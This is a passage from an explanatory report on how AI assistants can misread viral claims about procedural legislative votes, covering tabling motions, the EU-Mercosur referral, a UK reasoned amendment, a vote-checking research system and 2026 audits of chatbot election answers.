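| Patriots for Europe | 72 | 1 | 7 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 35 | 39 | 0 |
| Renew Europe | 24 | 46 | 0 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 36 | 12 | 1 |
| The Left | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-attached members | 27 | 0 | 1 |

Nationality sometimes mattered more. All 79 French members and all 48 Polish members who voted supported the referral, whatever their group.

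Parliament also rejected a second, very similar request that day, from the Patriots for Europe, by 402 votes to 225, with 13 abstentions. A post could truthfully say that 402 members voted against asking the Court to examine the deal and still mislead readers about the outcome. At least 17 of those 402 had just voted for the first request, because only 385 members had opposed it, abstained or missed the vote. An assistant has to check which of the two requests a post refers to.

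A model should also be careful about who proposed these motions. *The Haunted EU-Mercosur Agreement*, an analysis from the American Society of International Law, attributes the successful motion to the European People's Party. This is almost certainly a mistake, because three-quarters of the party's voting members opposed the motion, and Il Sole 24 Ore (2026) reported that about 150 members from the Left, the Greens and the Liberals had signed it.

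Most headlines described the vote reasonably well. PBS's *EU lawmakers vote to hold up Mercosur trade agreement over legal concerns* (2026) and Hallam's *European Parliament votes to delay Mercosur deal in court* (2026) both accurately reported a delay. Ara's *The European Parliament puts more obstacles in the way* (2026) was much less accurate. It reported that Parliament had voted to "denounce" the pact on the grounds that it broke the treaties, when Parliament had asked the Court whether the pact broke them. In English, denouncing a treaty also means withdrawing from it, so an assistant that read the word that way would wrongly say that Parliament had voted to withdraw. The Catalan newspaper may have been translating "denunciar", which can mean filing a complaint.

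Even the accurate headlines give little indication of what happened next. The EU has applied the trade part provisionally since 1 May 2026, despite the referral. Poland asked the Court to suspend this, but the Court's vice-president refused on 29 September because Poland had not shown that serious and irreparable damage was likely. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland's application* (2026) makes clear that Poland's case is separate from Parliament's request. An assistant could easily confuse the two and report that the Court has already approved the agreement.

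The delay may even have worked against some of the people who voted for it. Bernd Lange, who chairs Parliament's trade committee, wrote on X that opponents should vote against ratification "instead of using delaying tactics under the guise of legal review" (quoted in Newsday, 2026). He supported the deal, so this account of their motives should be attributed to him. Thomas Waitz, an Austrian Green who helped initiate the request, told DW (2026) that the legal concerns were legitimate. But Lange had a point about tactics, because the EU would have to repeal its decision to apply the agreement provisionally if Parliament refused consent, according to ASIL. Parliament cannot hold that vote until the Court gives its opinion, which could take until early 2028, according to MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026).

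## Votes to table a measure or otherwise stop it without a final vote

In the US Congress, a measure that members vote to table usually doesn't come back, whereas one sent to a committee or a court still can. The motion to table needs only a simple majority and allows no debate, so leaders can use it to end a proposal within minutes. A yes vote works against whatever the motion would table. In September 2025 the Senate voted to table an amendment on the government's files about Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and sex offender. News From The States explained that the vote effectively stopped the Senate from considering the amendment.

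Members sometimes table a proposal to remove a provision. On 8 August 2026 the Senate voted 61–32 to table an amendment to H.R. 6500, which the Senate Press Gallery's *Senate schedule* identifies as the vehicle for a stopgap funding measure. The Voteview database entry *119th Congress > Senate > Vote 886* (2026) describes the amendment as "To strike section 2019." The senators who voted yes were therefore voting to keep section 2019. To explain the vote correctly, a model has to recognize both that tabling blocks the amendment and that the amendment would have removed the section.

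Tabling can even protect a bill. After passing a bill, a chamber could in principle reconsider the vote, so it routinely tables the motion to reconsider, which makes the result final. The House did this on 11 February 2026 after it passed S. 1383, according to the action list in Congress Docket's *SAVE America Act*. Anyone who searched that list for "table" might conclude that the House had shelved the bill.

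In Britain, to table something is to put it forward. Valerie Vaz, a Labour MP, wrote in *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill Second Reading* that "an amendment was tabled, seeking to reject the bill altogether". A model that applied the American meaning would report that MPs had set the amendment aside, when they voted on it. Conversely, a British reader who learns that the Senate "tabled" the Epstein amendment may think that senators proposed releasing the files. An assistant can avoid this confusion by writing "proposed" or "set aside" instead of "tabled".

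### Maine's "ought not to pass" reports

Maine's legislature also has a motion on which a yes vote opposes the bill. After a committee studies a bill, its majority may recommend that the bill "ought not to pass", and the chamber then votes on whether to accept that report. On 9 June 2025 the Maine Senate voted 18 to 16 to accept such a report on LD 1974, "An Act to Affirm Parental Rights". The Maine State Senate's *Roll Call #422* (2025) shows the bill's title at the top and lists under "Yea" the 18 senators who voted against the bill.

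This vote comes much closer to a judgment on the merits than most motions to table, because legislators were deciding whether to follow a recommendation that the bill fail. A post claiming that the 18 "voted against a parental rights bill" would be fair, although the title gives little information about what the bill would have done. An assistant is more likely to make the mistake of saying that they supported it.

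It is also easy to misreport how individual senators voted. The sheet records each vote as an X in one of four columns, for yes, no, absent and excused. If software copies the sheet as plain text, the columns can collapse and leave only a name followed by an X. The totals are still there, but an assistant working from that text shouldn't guess how any one senator voted.

### The veterans bill that the Senate did not table

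S. 1383 began as a bill to create a committee that would advise the Department of Veterans Affairs on access for disabled veterans. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 18 December 2025. In February the House replaced the entire text with the SAVE America Act, which would require people to prove citizenship when they register for federal elections and show photo identification when they vote. The House passed this version 218–213 and returned it to the Senate. The bill kept its old number and, in many records, its old title.

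The Congressional Record shows that on 24 March 2026 the Senate tabled two motions connected with the bill, each by a vote of 53–47. Senators did not table the bill itself, though it would be natural to assume they had. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, had moved to suspend a Senate rule. John Thune, the Republican leader, had made the other motion a week earlier. It would have sent the House's text to the Rules Committee with instructions to return it at once with an amendment.

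Thune was probably making room for a new amendment and motion. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Floor Activity* (2026), the amendments attached to his motion fell with it. He then withdrew another amendment, offered one by Jon Husted of Ohio that would require photo identification to vote, and made a new motion to refer.

| Date (2026) | Question on S. 1383 | Yes–no | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
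| 17 March | Take up the House's version | 51–48 | The Senate began considering it |
| 21 March | End debate on Schumer's motion | 41–49 | Schumer's motion stayed pending |
| 24 March | Table Schumer's motion | 53–47 | Schumer's motion ended |
| 24 March | Table Thune's motion to refer | 53–47 | Thune replaced it with a new one |
| 26 March | End debate on Husted's amendment | 53–47 | The vote fell short of three-fifths |

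The SAVE America Act was still before the Senate two days after it was supposedly tabled. It did not fail there until 4 June, when senators voted on it as an amendment during debate on an immigration funding package, as Michigan Public's *Republicans' sweeping election overhaul fails in the Senate* (2026) reports.

Legis1, a political data company, published contradictory accounts of the March votes. One article claimed that a 53–47 vote to table had "effectively killed" the bill, and another claimed that Republicans had "moved a veterans bill forward" by defeating a Democratic attempt to delay it. Both are wrong. The second article also omits the House's replacement of the text, and wrongly attributes Thune's motion to the Democrats and dates the vote to 20 May. Listening Post's *Bill Advances Veterans Accessibility Committee* (2026), labelled "AI-generated", likewise claims that the vote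 brought the veterans' committee closer. Legis1 explains in *Data-driven reporting for a more transparent Congress* that it uses AI-assisted processes to turn its data into drafts, but that doesn't establish that AI caused the errors in its two articles.

Schumer offered a third slogan just before the vote to table his motion, when he told the Senate that the motion would provide a path to pay workers at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers. He said he would vote against tabling "because I want to see the TSA workers paid". A post could then accuse 53 Republicans of voting against the screeners' pay. The Senate's summary describes the motion only as one to let the Rules Committee consider a pending motion, so an explanation should attribute the link to pay to Schumer. The vote is also weak evidence that Republicans wanted the screeners to go unpaid,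 because Thune moved the same day to take up the funding bill for the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA.

Entries in several databases could lead to these mistakes. Voteview's *119th Congress > Senate > Vote 726* (2026) pairs the words "On the Motion to Table" with the bill's old veterans title. ARLnow's *A bill to establish the Veterans Advisory Committee on Equal Access* labels both votes "On the Motion to Table S. 1383". Congress Docket attaches the result "Motion to Table Agreed to" to the House's roll call 68, a failed motion to send the bill to committee, apparently because the Senate's vote had the same number. The Senate Periodical Press Gallery's *Tuesday, March 24, 2026* (2026) is a much better record, because it names both motions and calls the bill the SAVE America Act.

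These votes can't be told apart by their count, because Republicans held 53 seats and any strict party-line vote with every senator present would come out 53–47. An assistant needs both the date and the vote number, since the date alone leaves two possible votes here. The House had already removed the proposal for a disabled veterans' advisory committee from the bill, so senators were not deciding on it in either vote.

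### The Epstein files amendment

The September 2025 vote is a more ordinary case of tabling. Schumer had proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that would require the attorney general to publish documents related to Epstein. He also filed for cloture on the amendment, which would have forced a vote within days. Thune moved to table it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he called it "a political stunt". The motion passed 51–49, according to the Congressional Record for 10 September. Every Democrat voted no, as did two Republicans, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky.

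Roll Call's *Schumer looks to force Epstein vote into NDAA debate* (2025) reports that the Senate tabled Schumer's cloture motion. But the Congressional Record shows that Thune moved to table amendment 3849 itself, as does the Senate Periodical Press Gallery's *Wednesday, September 10, 2025* (2025). The practical effect was the same, since tabling either one would have prevented the later vote.

No fact-checking organization appears to have rated claims about this vote, so an assistant would have to work from the record. It could accurately say that 51 Republicans voted to block an amendment that would have released the Epstein files. Saying that those 51 Republicans want the files kept secret would be a claim about their opinions, and at least one of them has publicly disputed it.

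That senator, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, called the vote procedural in NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Block a Democrat-Led Effort to Release the Epstein Files* and predicted that the amendment would be "stripped out on the back end". If a measure with the force of law came to the floor, he said, "I'd vote for it in a heartbeat." Hawley told reporters that he had voted against tabling because he thought the government should release the files.

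Tillis's explanation isn't very convincing. If negotiators were certain to remove the amendment later, he could have voted to keep it with little risk, and if they left it in, it would have become law with the rest of the bill. Still, in November 2025 the Senate passed a separate bill to release the files by unanimous consent, which any one senator could have blocked. That fits what Tillis had promised, but it doesn't show how most of the 51 felt in September, because President Trump had dropped his opposition by the time the bill passed.

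Thune could also have prevented the September vote. The Senate limits how many amendments can be pending at once, and a majority leader can "fill the amendment tree" by taking every available place. Immediately after the vote, Thune offered a series of amendments that did little except change the law's effective date, in one case from two days after enactment to three. If he had done this before Schumer acted, there would have been no roll call on the Epstein files for anyone to post. So an assistant that finds no vote on a measure should not conclude that nobody blocked it.

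### Whether tabling a measure means opposing it

People have good reason to treat a vote to table a measure as a vote against it. Tabling ends the measure just as voting it down would, and members know this when they vote. Leaders often choose the motion because it spares their members a direct vote on something popular. If voters accepted "it was only procedural" as a complete defense, a majority could kill any proposal without any of its members having to answer for it.

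The usual reply is that a member can support an idea and still object to the timing, to the bill that carries it or to other text attached to it. Tillis objected to the choice of bill. This reply can be sincere, but a member who disliked the idea would say the same thing. One way to test it is to look for an earlier or later vote on the idea where the stated obstacle was absent. The explanation is believable if the member supported the idea in that vote, and much weaker if the member finds a new objection each time.

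Even when the explanation is believable, the member still helped to stop the measure. An assistant can state that fact without claiming to know the member's opinion of the measure. "Voted to block" is usually the right phrase for a vote to table an amendment, as long as the amendment itself was tabled. On S. 1383, even "voted to block the bill" would be false.

### The grooming gangs vote

The objection to attached text was strongest in a British case. On 8 January 2025 the House of Commons debated the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill at second reading, when MPs decide whether a bill should go forward in principle. The Conservatives proposed a "reasoned amendment", a motion to refuse the bill a second reading for stated reasons. TheyWorkForYou's *Reasoned amendment on Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2025) prints the full text, most of which defends academies, state-funded schools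 with more freedom over pay and teaching. Only the final lines call on the government to draw up new proposals, including a national inquiry into grooming gangs, groups of men who sexually exploited children.

MPs rejected the amendment by 364 votes to 111. They then gave the bill its second reading without a recorded vote, as TheyWorkForYou's *Second Reading* (2025) shows. The amendment would have killed the bill if it had passed, according to BBC News' *MPs vote against Tory call for new grooming gangs inquiry*. Its text only called on the government to propose an inquiry, so passing it would not have set one up.

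Silver's GB News article (2025), headlined *Labour votes down national inquiry on grooming gangs*, also states that MPs rejected the bill by 364 to 111, but they had rejected the amendment and the bill survived. In *Conservatives force a vote on national inquiry into grooming gangs* (2025), the Conservative Party told supporters that the vote had been on holding an inquiry. Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, said it was "shocking" that Conservatives would try to block a bill to help vulnerable children. He also read too much into the amendment, which expressly welcomed the bill's child-protection measures and whose objections were mostly to its schools policy.

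Perran Moon, a Labour MP who voted no, later wrote in *Cornwall's voice* that "we did NOT vote against a national grooming gang enquiry in January". He was right about what the amendment would have done to the bill, but he left out that the government opposed an inquiry at the time for other reasons. On the day of the vote, Starmer argued that there had already been several inquiries and that another would delay the action victims wanted.

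A later debate separates the two objections. On 11 February, Neil O'Brien, a Conservative, proposed a clause that would have required an inquiry within three months of the bill becoming law, so a member could support it without stopping the bill. In the committee debate, printed in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 15* (2025), Labour members still argued against it. Tom Hayes wanted the money to go directly to survivors. Catherine Atkinson said that an earlier inquiry had already spent two years on organized networks and covered most of the same questions. Both are reasonable arguments against holding the inquiry itself. The threat to the schools bill gave Labour MPs a sufficient reason to vote no in January, but some of them clearly had other reasons too.

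Individual MPs differed from their party. O'Brien named Sarah Champion and Paul Waugh, who had both voted no on 8 January, among the Labour politicians who backed some form of national inquiry. Walters (2025), in *'Stop playing games!' Labour MP defends voting down Tory calls*, reported that Waugh had called for one in January. Neither account establishes that he or Champion already held this view on the day of the vote, but a post that used the vote to describe their position would have been out of date within weeks. In June the government agreed to an inquiry after an official audit recommended one.

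Beyond the Vote's *Reasoned amendment on Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2025), a published explanation of the vote, credits its analysis to "Claude 4.x", a family of language models from Anthropic. It correctly explains that the amendment would have stopped the bill, which many posts omitted. But its main summary never mentions grooming gangs or an inquiry, which appear only further down, in notes on individual speeches. A reader checking the viral claim could easily conclude that someone had made it up.

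The site also makes smaller errors. It lists Jim Shannon as a member of the SDLP, an Irish nationalist party, but he belongs to the unionist DUP. It counts six Reform UK votes for the amendment, although the party had only five MPs at the time. The extra vote probably appears because the site groups MPs by their present party, since its table includes parties that did not exist in January 2025.

TheyWorkForYou names only 362 MPs who voted no, two fewer than the announced total. The two tellers, who count the votes for that side, probably don't explain the gap, because including tellers would also give 113 votes in favor instead of 111. An assistant should give the announced result and not invent a reason for the gap.

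### How adjournment ended a child-welfare bill in Maine

A legislature can also stop a bill by adjourning without a final vote on it. On the last day of its session in April 2026, Maine's legislature was considering a bill to let members of its watchdog committee see confidential files when investigating the deaths of children involved with the state's welfare system. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, opposed the bill. Her chief lawyer had testified that it lacked safeguards against disclosure and could put federal funding at risk.

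Bangor Daily News (2026) reported that the bill passed easily in the House that morning and then passed the Senate 22–9. It went back to the House, where a few Democrats joined Republicans in opposing Speaker Ryan Fecteau's attempt to adjourn for the year. Three hours later, Senate Democrats moved to adjourn the Senate for the year. The motion passed 16–12, with seven senators absent, and the bill died.

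The two Senate votes can't both measure support for the bill. At least three of the 16 senators who voted to adjourn must have voted for the bill earlier that day, because only nine senators had voted against it and four had not voted. Rick Bennett, an independent who was running for governor, backed the bill and voted to adjourn. Craig Hickman, the Democrat who sponsored the bill, voted against adjourning, as did two other Democrats.

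A senator could have wanted to adjourn for reasons unrelated to child welfare, such as the late hour or other unfinished business. But Republicans objected to the motion by citing years of scrutiny of the state's health department over child deaths, so senators probably knew that the bill was at stake. A post could accurately say that the 16 senators killed the bill, but not that all of them opposed it. An assistant that looked only for votes listed under the bill's number could make a worse mistake. It would find the 22–9 vote and might tell the reader that the Senate supported the bill, without mentioning that the Senate also killed it.

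## How assistants find the right vote and reliable sources

An assistant has to find the right vote before explaining it, which is hard when the vote isn't listed under the bill, as with Maine's adjournment. Assistants usually find votes by retrieval, which means looking up documents or database records before writing an answer. Retrieval can return the wrong vote, or a web page that describes the right vote badly.

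### Databases and web pages

A structured database of votes stores each roll call in fixed fields, such as the date, chamber, bill number, motion and each member's choice. An assistant that knows the bill and the motion can find the exact record. But posts don't use the database's vocabulary. A post might say that a senator voted against a stock-trading ban when the database lists her vote as "nay" on cloture on the motion to proceed to H.R. 7008, so the assistant has to work out which vote the post refers to.

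Web search works much better with ordinary language, because it looks for pages that resemble the reader's question. It can also find information missing from roll calls, such as Susan Collins's explanation of her vote to take up the tax bill. But anyone can write a web page, old pages stay online after the rules change, and the pages that best match a viral post may repeat its claim.

With either method, an assistant that finds the right bill must still find the right vote. The House held four floor roll calls in two days while considering H.R. 7008. Two were on the special rule, a separate resolution with its own number, so a lookup under "H.R. 7008" could easily return only the votes on recommittal and passage. Most of the 13 Democrats who backed the bill voted "yea" on both, although a "yea" on recommittal supports sending the bill back to committee and a "yea" on passage supports passing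 it.

If a post gives only a name and the words "voted against", several votes may fit, as with the two tabling votes on S. 1383. The assistant should say so instead of quietly choosing one.

### A system built to check voting claims

The closest published test of this step is *Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics* (Devasier, Mediratta and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Texas at Arlington. It presents a system that checks claims about votes in Congress against official records. The system uses frame semantics, a linguistic theory that treats a word like "vote" as a small scene with fixed roles, here a voter and an issue. The system handles a claim in five steps.

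1. It extracts the voter and the issue. In "Marco Rubio voted against the bipartisan Violence Against Women Act", the voter is Rubio and the issue is the act.
2. It matches the voter to a member of Congress, using lists of nicknames and preferred names so that "Ted Cruz" leads to Rafael Edward Cruz. If two members share a name, it picks the more recent one.
3. It matches the issue to bills. A small model converts the issue and the bills into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the system ranks the bills by how close they are.
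4. It gives a language model the claim, a summary of each bill it found and the member's vote. The model decides whether that vote supports the claim, refutes it, is inconclusive or is irrelevant.
5. A language model combines these labels into a verdict on a five-point scale from "false" to "true".

The database holds 342,466 bills and 22,447 roll calls. For the test, Devasier and colleagues started with 21,024 PolitiFact articles published before April 2022 and found 1,552 that mentioned voting. They kept 79 that dealt with a vote and cited Congress's website. Those articles cited 190 bills, with a median of one per article.

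| What the test measured | Score | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Right member identified | 97.5% | 79 claims |
| Cited bills that the database contained | 56.8% | 190 bills |
| Cited bills in the top ten, searching with the full claim | 14.3% | All cited bills, including those missing from the database |
| Cited bills in the top ten, searching with the extracted issue | 16.5% | The same |
| GPT-4o's verdict, with no records to consult | 4.4% | Unclear |
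| The system's verdict, all claims | 7.6% | 79 claims |
| The system's verdict, leaving out claims with no relevant evidence | 20.7% | About 29 claims |

The system correctly identified the politician 77 times out of 79 but missed most of the cited bills. Recall, the share of cited bills that appeared among the first ten results, rose from 0.143 to 0.165 when the system searched with the issue alone. Devasier and colleagues present this as a 14% improvement, but that figure is relative. The absolute gain is 2.2 percentage points, or roughly four more bills out of 190.

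### Why the scores are so low

The database lacked more than two-fifths of the bills that PolitiFact cited, so even a perfect search could not have scored above 0.568. The missing bills explain only part of the failure, because the system found less than a third of the cited bills that the database did contain.

Most of the remaining difficulty comes from the gap between how people describe bills and how legislatures name them. Devasier and colleagues give the example of the STOP School Violence Act of 2018, which someone might describe as expanding access to guns in schools, though the bill doesn't use those words. Keyword search had a recall of only 0.048. One of OpenAI's commercial models for comparing texts did worse, at 0.032, and a much smaller model trained for search did best. In the same kind of test on economic and social statistics, where the system had to choose among only 434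 tables, recall in the top five results reached 0.726.

On verdicts, the system with access to records scored 7.6% across all the claims, which is the fairer number to compare with GPT-4o's 4.4%. Its score of 20.7% leaves out every claim for which it found nothing relevant, so it doesn't show that access to records made the model almost five times as accurate.

The percentages also imply some very small counts. Six correct verdicts out of 79 is 7.6%, and six out of 29 is 20.7%. So the jump from one to the other probably reflects no additional correct verdicts at all, only 50 fewer claims in the denominator. (The 4.4% is odd, since three correct out of 79 would be 3.8% and four would be 5.1%. GPT-4o may have rated a different number of claims.)

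Six out of 29 is also unimpressive, because a program that always gave the most common rating would have done at least as well. With five possible ratings, at least one must apply to six or more of the 29 claims. The scoring was strict, as a verdict of "mostly false" earned nothing if PolitiFact had chosen "false". Devasier and colleagues also noticed that the system leaned towards "false", and suggest this is because one contradictory record is enough to disprove a claim, whereas proving one can take many.

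GPT-4o scored far below the 20% that random guessing would average, too far for ignorance alone to explain. Perhaps it often declined to give a rating without evidence, a sensible choice that the test counted as failure.

All of this describes older technology. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and the system searched once with a fixed method, while a current assistant can try several searches, open the official page and notice that it has the wrong bill. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with newer models, so the 4.4% and 20.7% should not be quoted as the accuracy of today's assistants. The difficulty of matching a slogan to a bill number is more likely to have persisted, because it comes from how people write about legislation.

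### A vote without its motion

The system does not appear to separate procedural votes from final ones. The prompt in the fourth step has spaces for the bill summary, the vote and the claim, but not for the motion being voted on. The model therefore cannot distinguish a "Nay" on passing the bill from a "Nay" on taking it up.

One of the team's examples has this problem, although they don't discuss it. For the claim about Rubio, the system retrieved the Violence Against Women bill that the Senate passed in 2012, found that he had voted no, and correctly rated the claim true. It also retrieved two unrelated bills, one to create a commission on the attack of 6 January 2021 and one on domestic terrorism, and listed "Nay" beside both. But the Senate never voted on passing either bill, because each failed on cloture on the motion to proceed, as H.R. 7008 did.

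The model labelled both bills irrelevant, so no harm came of it here. If the claim had been that Rubio voted against the 6 January commission, the system would have had the right bill and the right vote, and nothing to warn it that the question was whether to begin debate. It would have been set up to overread. (His vote did help to block the commission, so dismissing the claim would have been wrong too.)

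Devasier and colleagues point out a related problem, which is that a yes vote can support a claim that someone voted "against" something, as when a member votes for a bill that bans abortion. The language model can work that out from the bill's summary. It can't work out that a yes vote on a motion to table goes against the measure, because the summary describes the bill and not the motion.

Another of their examples has the same problem as S. 1383, the veterans bill that became an elections bill. The claim was that Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had voted to slash Medicare by voting against "the debt ceiling bill". The system retrieved S. 1301, the Promoting Physical Activity for Americans Act, but the model labelled it irrelevant. In October 2021, however, Congress had used S. 1301 to raise the debt ceiling by $480 billion. The claim may have been about a different debt-ceiling vote,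 but S. 1301 was certainly relevant. The model probably rejected it because of its old title.

Much of this looks fixable. Official roll-call records generally name the motion, so a system could retrieve individual votes instead of bills and give the model each vote with the name of its motion. It would also need the text of the bill as it stood on the day of the vote. Neither change would help with a vote like Maine's adjournment, for which an assistant probably needs a news report.

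### The election audits of 2026

Most people who check a viral post will ask a general chatbot that searches the web, not a purpose-built system. Several organizations tested such chatbots before the November 2026 midterm elections, but they asked about election facts, such as deadlines, identification rules and candidates. None of these audits tested legislative procedure, so their error rates don't show how accurately chatbots explain it. The audits are useful mainly for showing how the errors arose.

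The most detailed study is from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies online manipulation. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) draws on 2,400 answers collected in June 2026 from six models, all with web search available. The questions covered ten states, in English and Spanish. Three-quarters were ordinary voter questions, and the rest were leading questions built around false or misleading claims.

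Of the 900 English answers to ordinary questions, 29% had a problem. About 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. Outdated and inaccurate answers are more alarming, and together they made up 12% of the answers in English and 18% in Spanish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best in English, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 84%. The other four models, from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and xAI, were between 61% and 66%.

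These results probably overstate how often voters across the country would get a bad answer, since ISD chose states with recent legal changes and a history of disputes. ISD also asked each question only once and reached five of the models through developer connections instead of the apps that voters use. Newer models have since overtaken all six.

In October, The Washington Post gave six chatbots the harder task of listing the races and candidates for addresses in every US county, which produced more than 3,000 guides (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). The chatbots did not name the address's congressional district in 48% of cases, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. Overall, about 11% of the guides named the wrong district and about 41% named the correct one.

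Those figures are easy to garble. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026), a Futurism article, gives both numbers correctly in the text, but the line under the headline is "A nearly 48-percent error rate." Leaving a district out of a voter guide is a different failure from sending someone to the wrong race. An assistant that retrieved the article and relied on the top of the page would repeat the mistake.

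ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the fewest wrong districts, mainly because they usually didn't name one. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than one address in five. When a roll call is disputed, it would often be better for an assistant to say it can't tell which vote a post means. That answer is disappointing, but it does less harm than confidently explaining a different vote.

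Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May on a third test, by a company called Forum AI, in which four leading chatbots failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" in 90% of their answers about elections. That figure combines three different faults. Nearly 36% of the answers had at least one factual error, which is the relevant figure for judging whether they were true.

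### How the companies responded

Amazon told the Post that it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and had stopped Alexa from making voter guides. Microsoft said it was looking into the results. Google said its systems automatically check claims against trusted data, which is hard to reconcile with an AI Mode answer that put a Maryland address in the wrong district and listed Steny Hoyer, who is retiring, as running for re-election. Perplexity declined to comment, and SpaceXAI did not reply.

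Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, an organization that compiles voting information with state and local election officials. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) added on 20 October that this information was now live in ChatGPT across languages. ISD had collected its answers four months earlier, so its results may not reflect the improvement. In the Post's findings, published on 24 October, Schaul and Duncan concluded that the partnerships had not prevented significant errors.

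Giving a chatbot a maintained database is a sensible response to the problem, and the Texas team attempted something close to this for Congress. But OpenAI describes the Democracy Works material as covering registration, deadlines, voting locations and other election requirements, so it wouldn't help a reader who wants to know what Tammy Baldwin's vote on the stock-trading bill decided.

### Errors copied from other websites

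Some of the chatbots' mistakes came from their sources. When the Post asked ChatGPT for a guide to an address in Burke County, Georgia, it cited myvotega.com and repeated the site's error, which put the county in the wrong congressional district. The site labels much of its content as AI-generated, and the man who runs it told Schaul and Duncan he was surprised ChatGPT had cited it. "I'm just a guy with a laptop," he said. He has since corrected the page.

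This applies to legislative votes more directly than anything else in the audits. A search for the vote could return pages like the inaccurate Legis1 and Listening Post articles on S. 1383. An assistant might even find two such pages that describe the vote as being about veterans and treat their agreement as confirmation.

Errors about obscure votes may also last longer, because few people will ever check an automated summary of a motion to table. By contrast, the owner of the Burke County page fixed it after a newspaper checked it. De la Fuente and colleagues similarly warn that their results may not extend to less visible civic processes, which get less official guidance and news coverage than elections, and that models may be more prone to misrepresent them. That worry is reasonable, but they didn't test it. There is also an argument against it, since a roll call doesn't change once the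 legislature has recorded it, while election rules change often.

Telling assistants to prefer official sources would help, though perhaps less than expected. In ISD's test, government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations on ordinary voter questions and only 38% of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate models. Official pages about legislation also have gaps, such as the one on voter ID in the Senate's page on H.R. 7008.

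A citation also doesn't guarantee that the source supports the answer. *AI and Elections*, a report by the US democracy organization States United, describes a study commissioned by The New York Times of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries often cited sources that did not support their claims, at rates from 37% to 56% depending on the model. The study used general questions, not political ones. Still, an answer about a roll call could link to the correct official page and describe a motion that doesn't appear there, and many readers would take the link as proof.

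Answers with no sources were worse. In ISD's test, only about a third of the English and Spanish answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were. ISD thinks the model had probably not searched in these cases. A reader checking a post has good reason to ask again if the answer doesn't link to the vote.

### Old rules and incomplete answers

Many of the errors in ISD's test came from rules that had changed. All six models gave the outdated answer, in English or Spanish, that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot just because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong, although a court had ruled against this in 2025. Five of the six gave an old deadline for Arizona voters to fix a signature problem. The deadline had been five business days after the election, but a temporary law had changed it to five calendar days.

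Explanations of legislative procedure can also go out of date. Many explanations of the motion to recommit from before the 2021 rule change are presumably still online, and they were accurate when written. An assistant that used one to explain the Iron Dome vote would wrongly tell the reader that Mikie Sherrill had voted against the money. The assistant has to compare the date of the explanation with the date of the vote, because checking that the source is reliable would not catch this error.

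ISD's most relevant result for viral posts concerns a small rule in Utah. Voters there are supposed to write four digits of an identification number on their mail ballots, but if they forget, officials can still verify them by signature. When ISD asked about the rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail for which the rule mattered, only 9 mentioned the four digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained the signature check.

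The models could evidently find the information, but they often left it out unless someone asked for it. A person who pastes in a post and types "is this true?" is asking a similarly broad question, and may not know about the procedural rule that changes the answer. Twelve answers about one rule in one state are limited evidence, but they suggest that "What exactly was the motion in this vote?" would get a better answer than "Did she vote against it?"

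The models did better on the leading questions in ISD's test. They rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and accepted it in only 4 out of 300. They did best on old allegations of election fraud, which journalists had covered heavily, and worse on vaguer worries. Five of the six models failed, in at least one of the two languages, to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. Journalists are unlikely to have heavily covered the subject of a post about last week's motion to recommit, so the assistant may have to work from the roll call and the rules without a journalist's explanation.

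## How well models judge whether a political claim is true

After finding the right vote, an assistant still has to judge how fairly the post describes it. Researchers usually test this by giving a model claims that professional fact-checkers have already rated and counting how often its ratings match theirs. The available tests cover political claims in general.

### How researchers score a verdict

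Many of these tests use ratings from PolitiFact, the site that judged Graham Platner's ad about Susan Collins. Its scale has six points. The table shows how DeVerna, Yan and colleagues defined each point for the models they tested in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), and how many test claims PolitiFact had placed at it.

| Rating | Meaning | Claims |
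|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing important missing | 639 |
| Mostly true | Accurate, but needs some clarification | 910 |
| Half true | Partly accurate, but omits important details or context | 907 |
| Mostly false | Partly true, but ignores facts that would change the impression | 929 |
| False | Inaccurate | 1,931 |
| Pants on Fire | Inaccurate and ridiculous | 821 |

A post about a procedural vote often belongs near the middle of this scale. The post about Tammy Baldwin and the stock-trading ban gets her vote right but leaves out what the motion was, so a careful fact-checker might call it half true or mostly false.

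The simplest score is accuracy, the share of claims on which the model's rating matches the fact-checker's. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one rating is much more common than the others. For example, if a test contains eight false claims and two true ones, a model that answers "false" every time is 80% accurate without distinguishing true claims from false ones.

A score called macro F1 exposes this. It grades the model on each rating separately and then averages the grades, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. The grade for a single rating is

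F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

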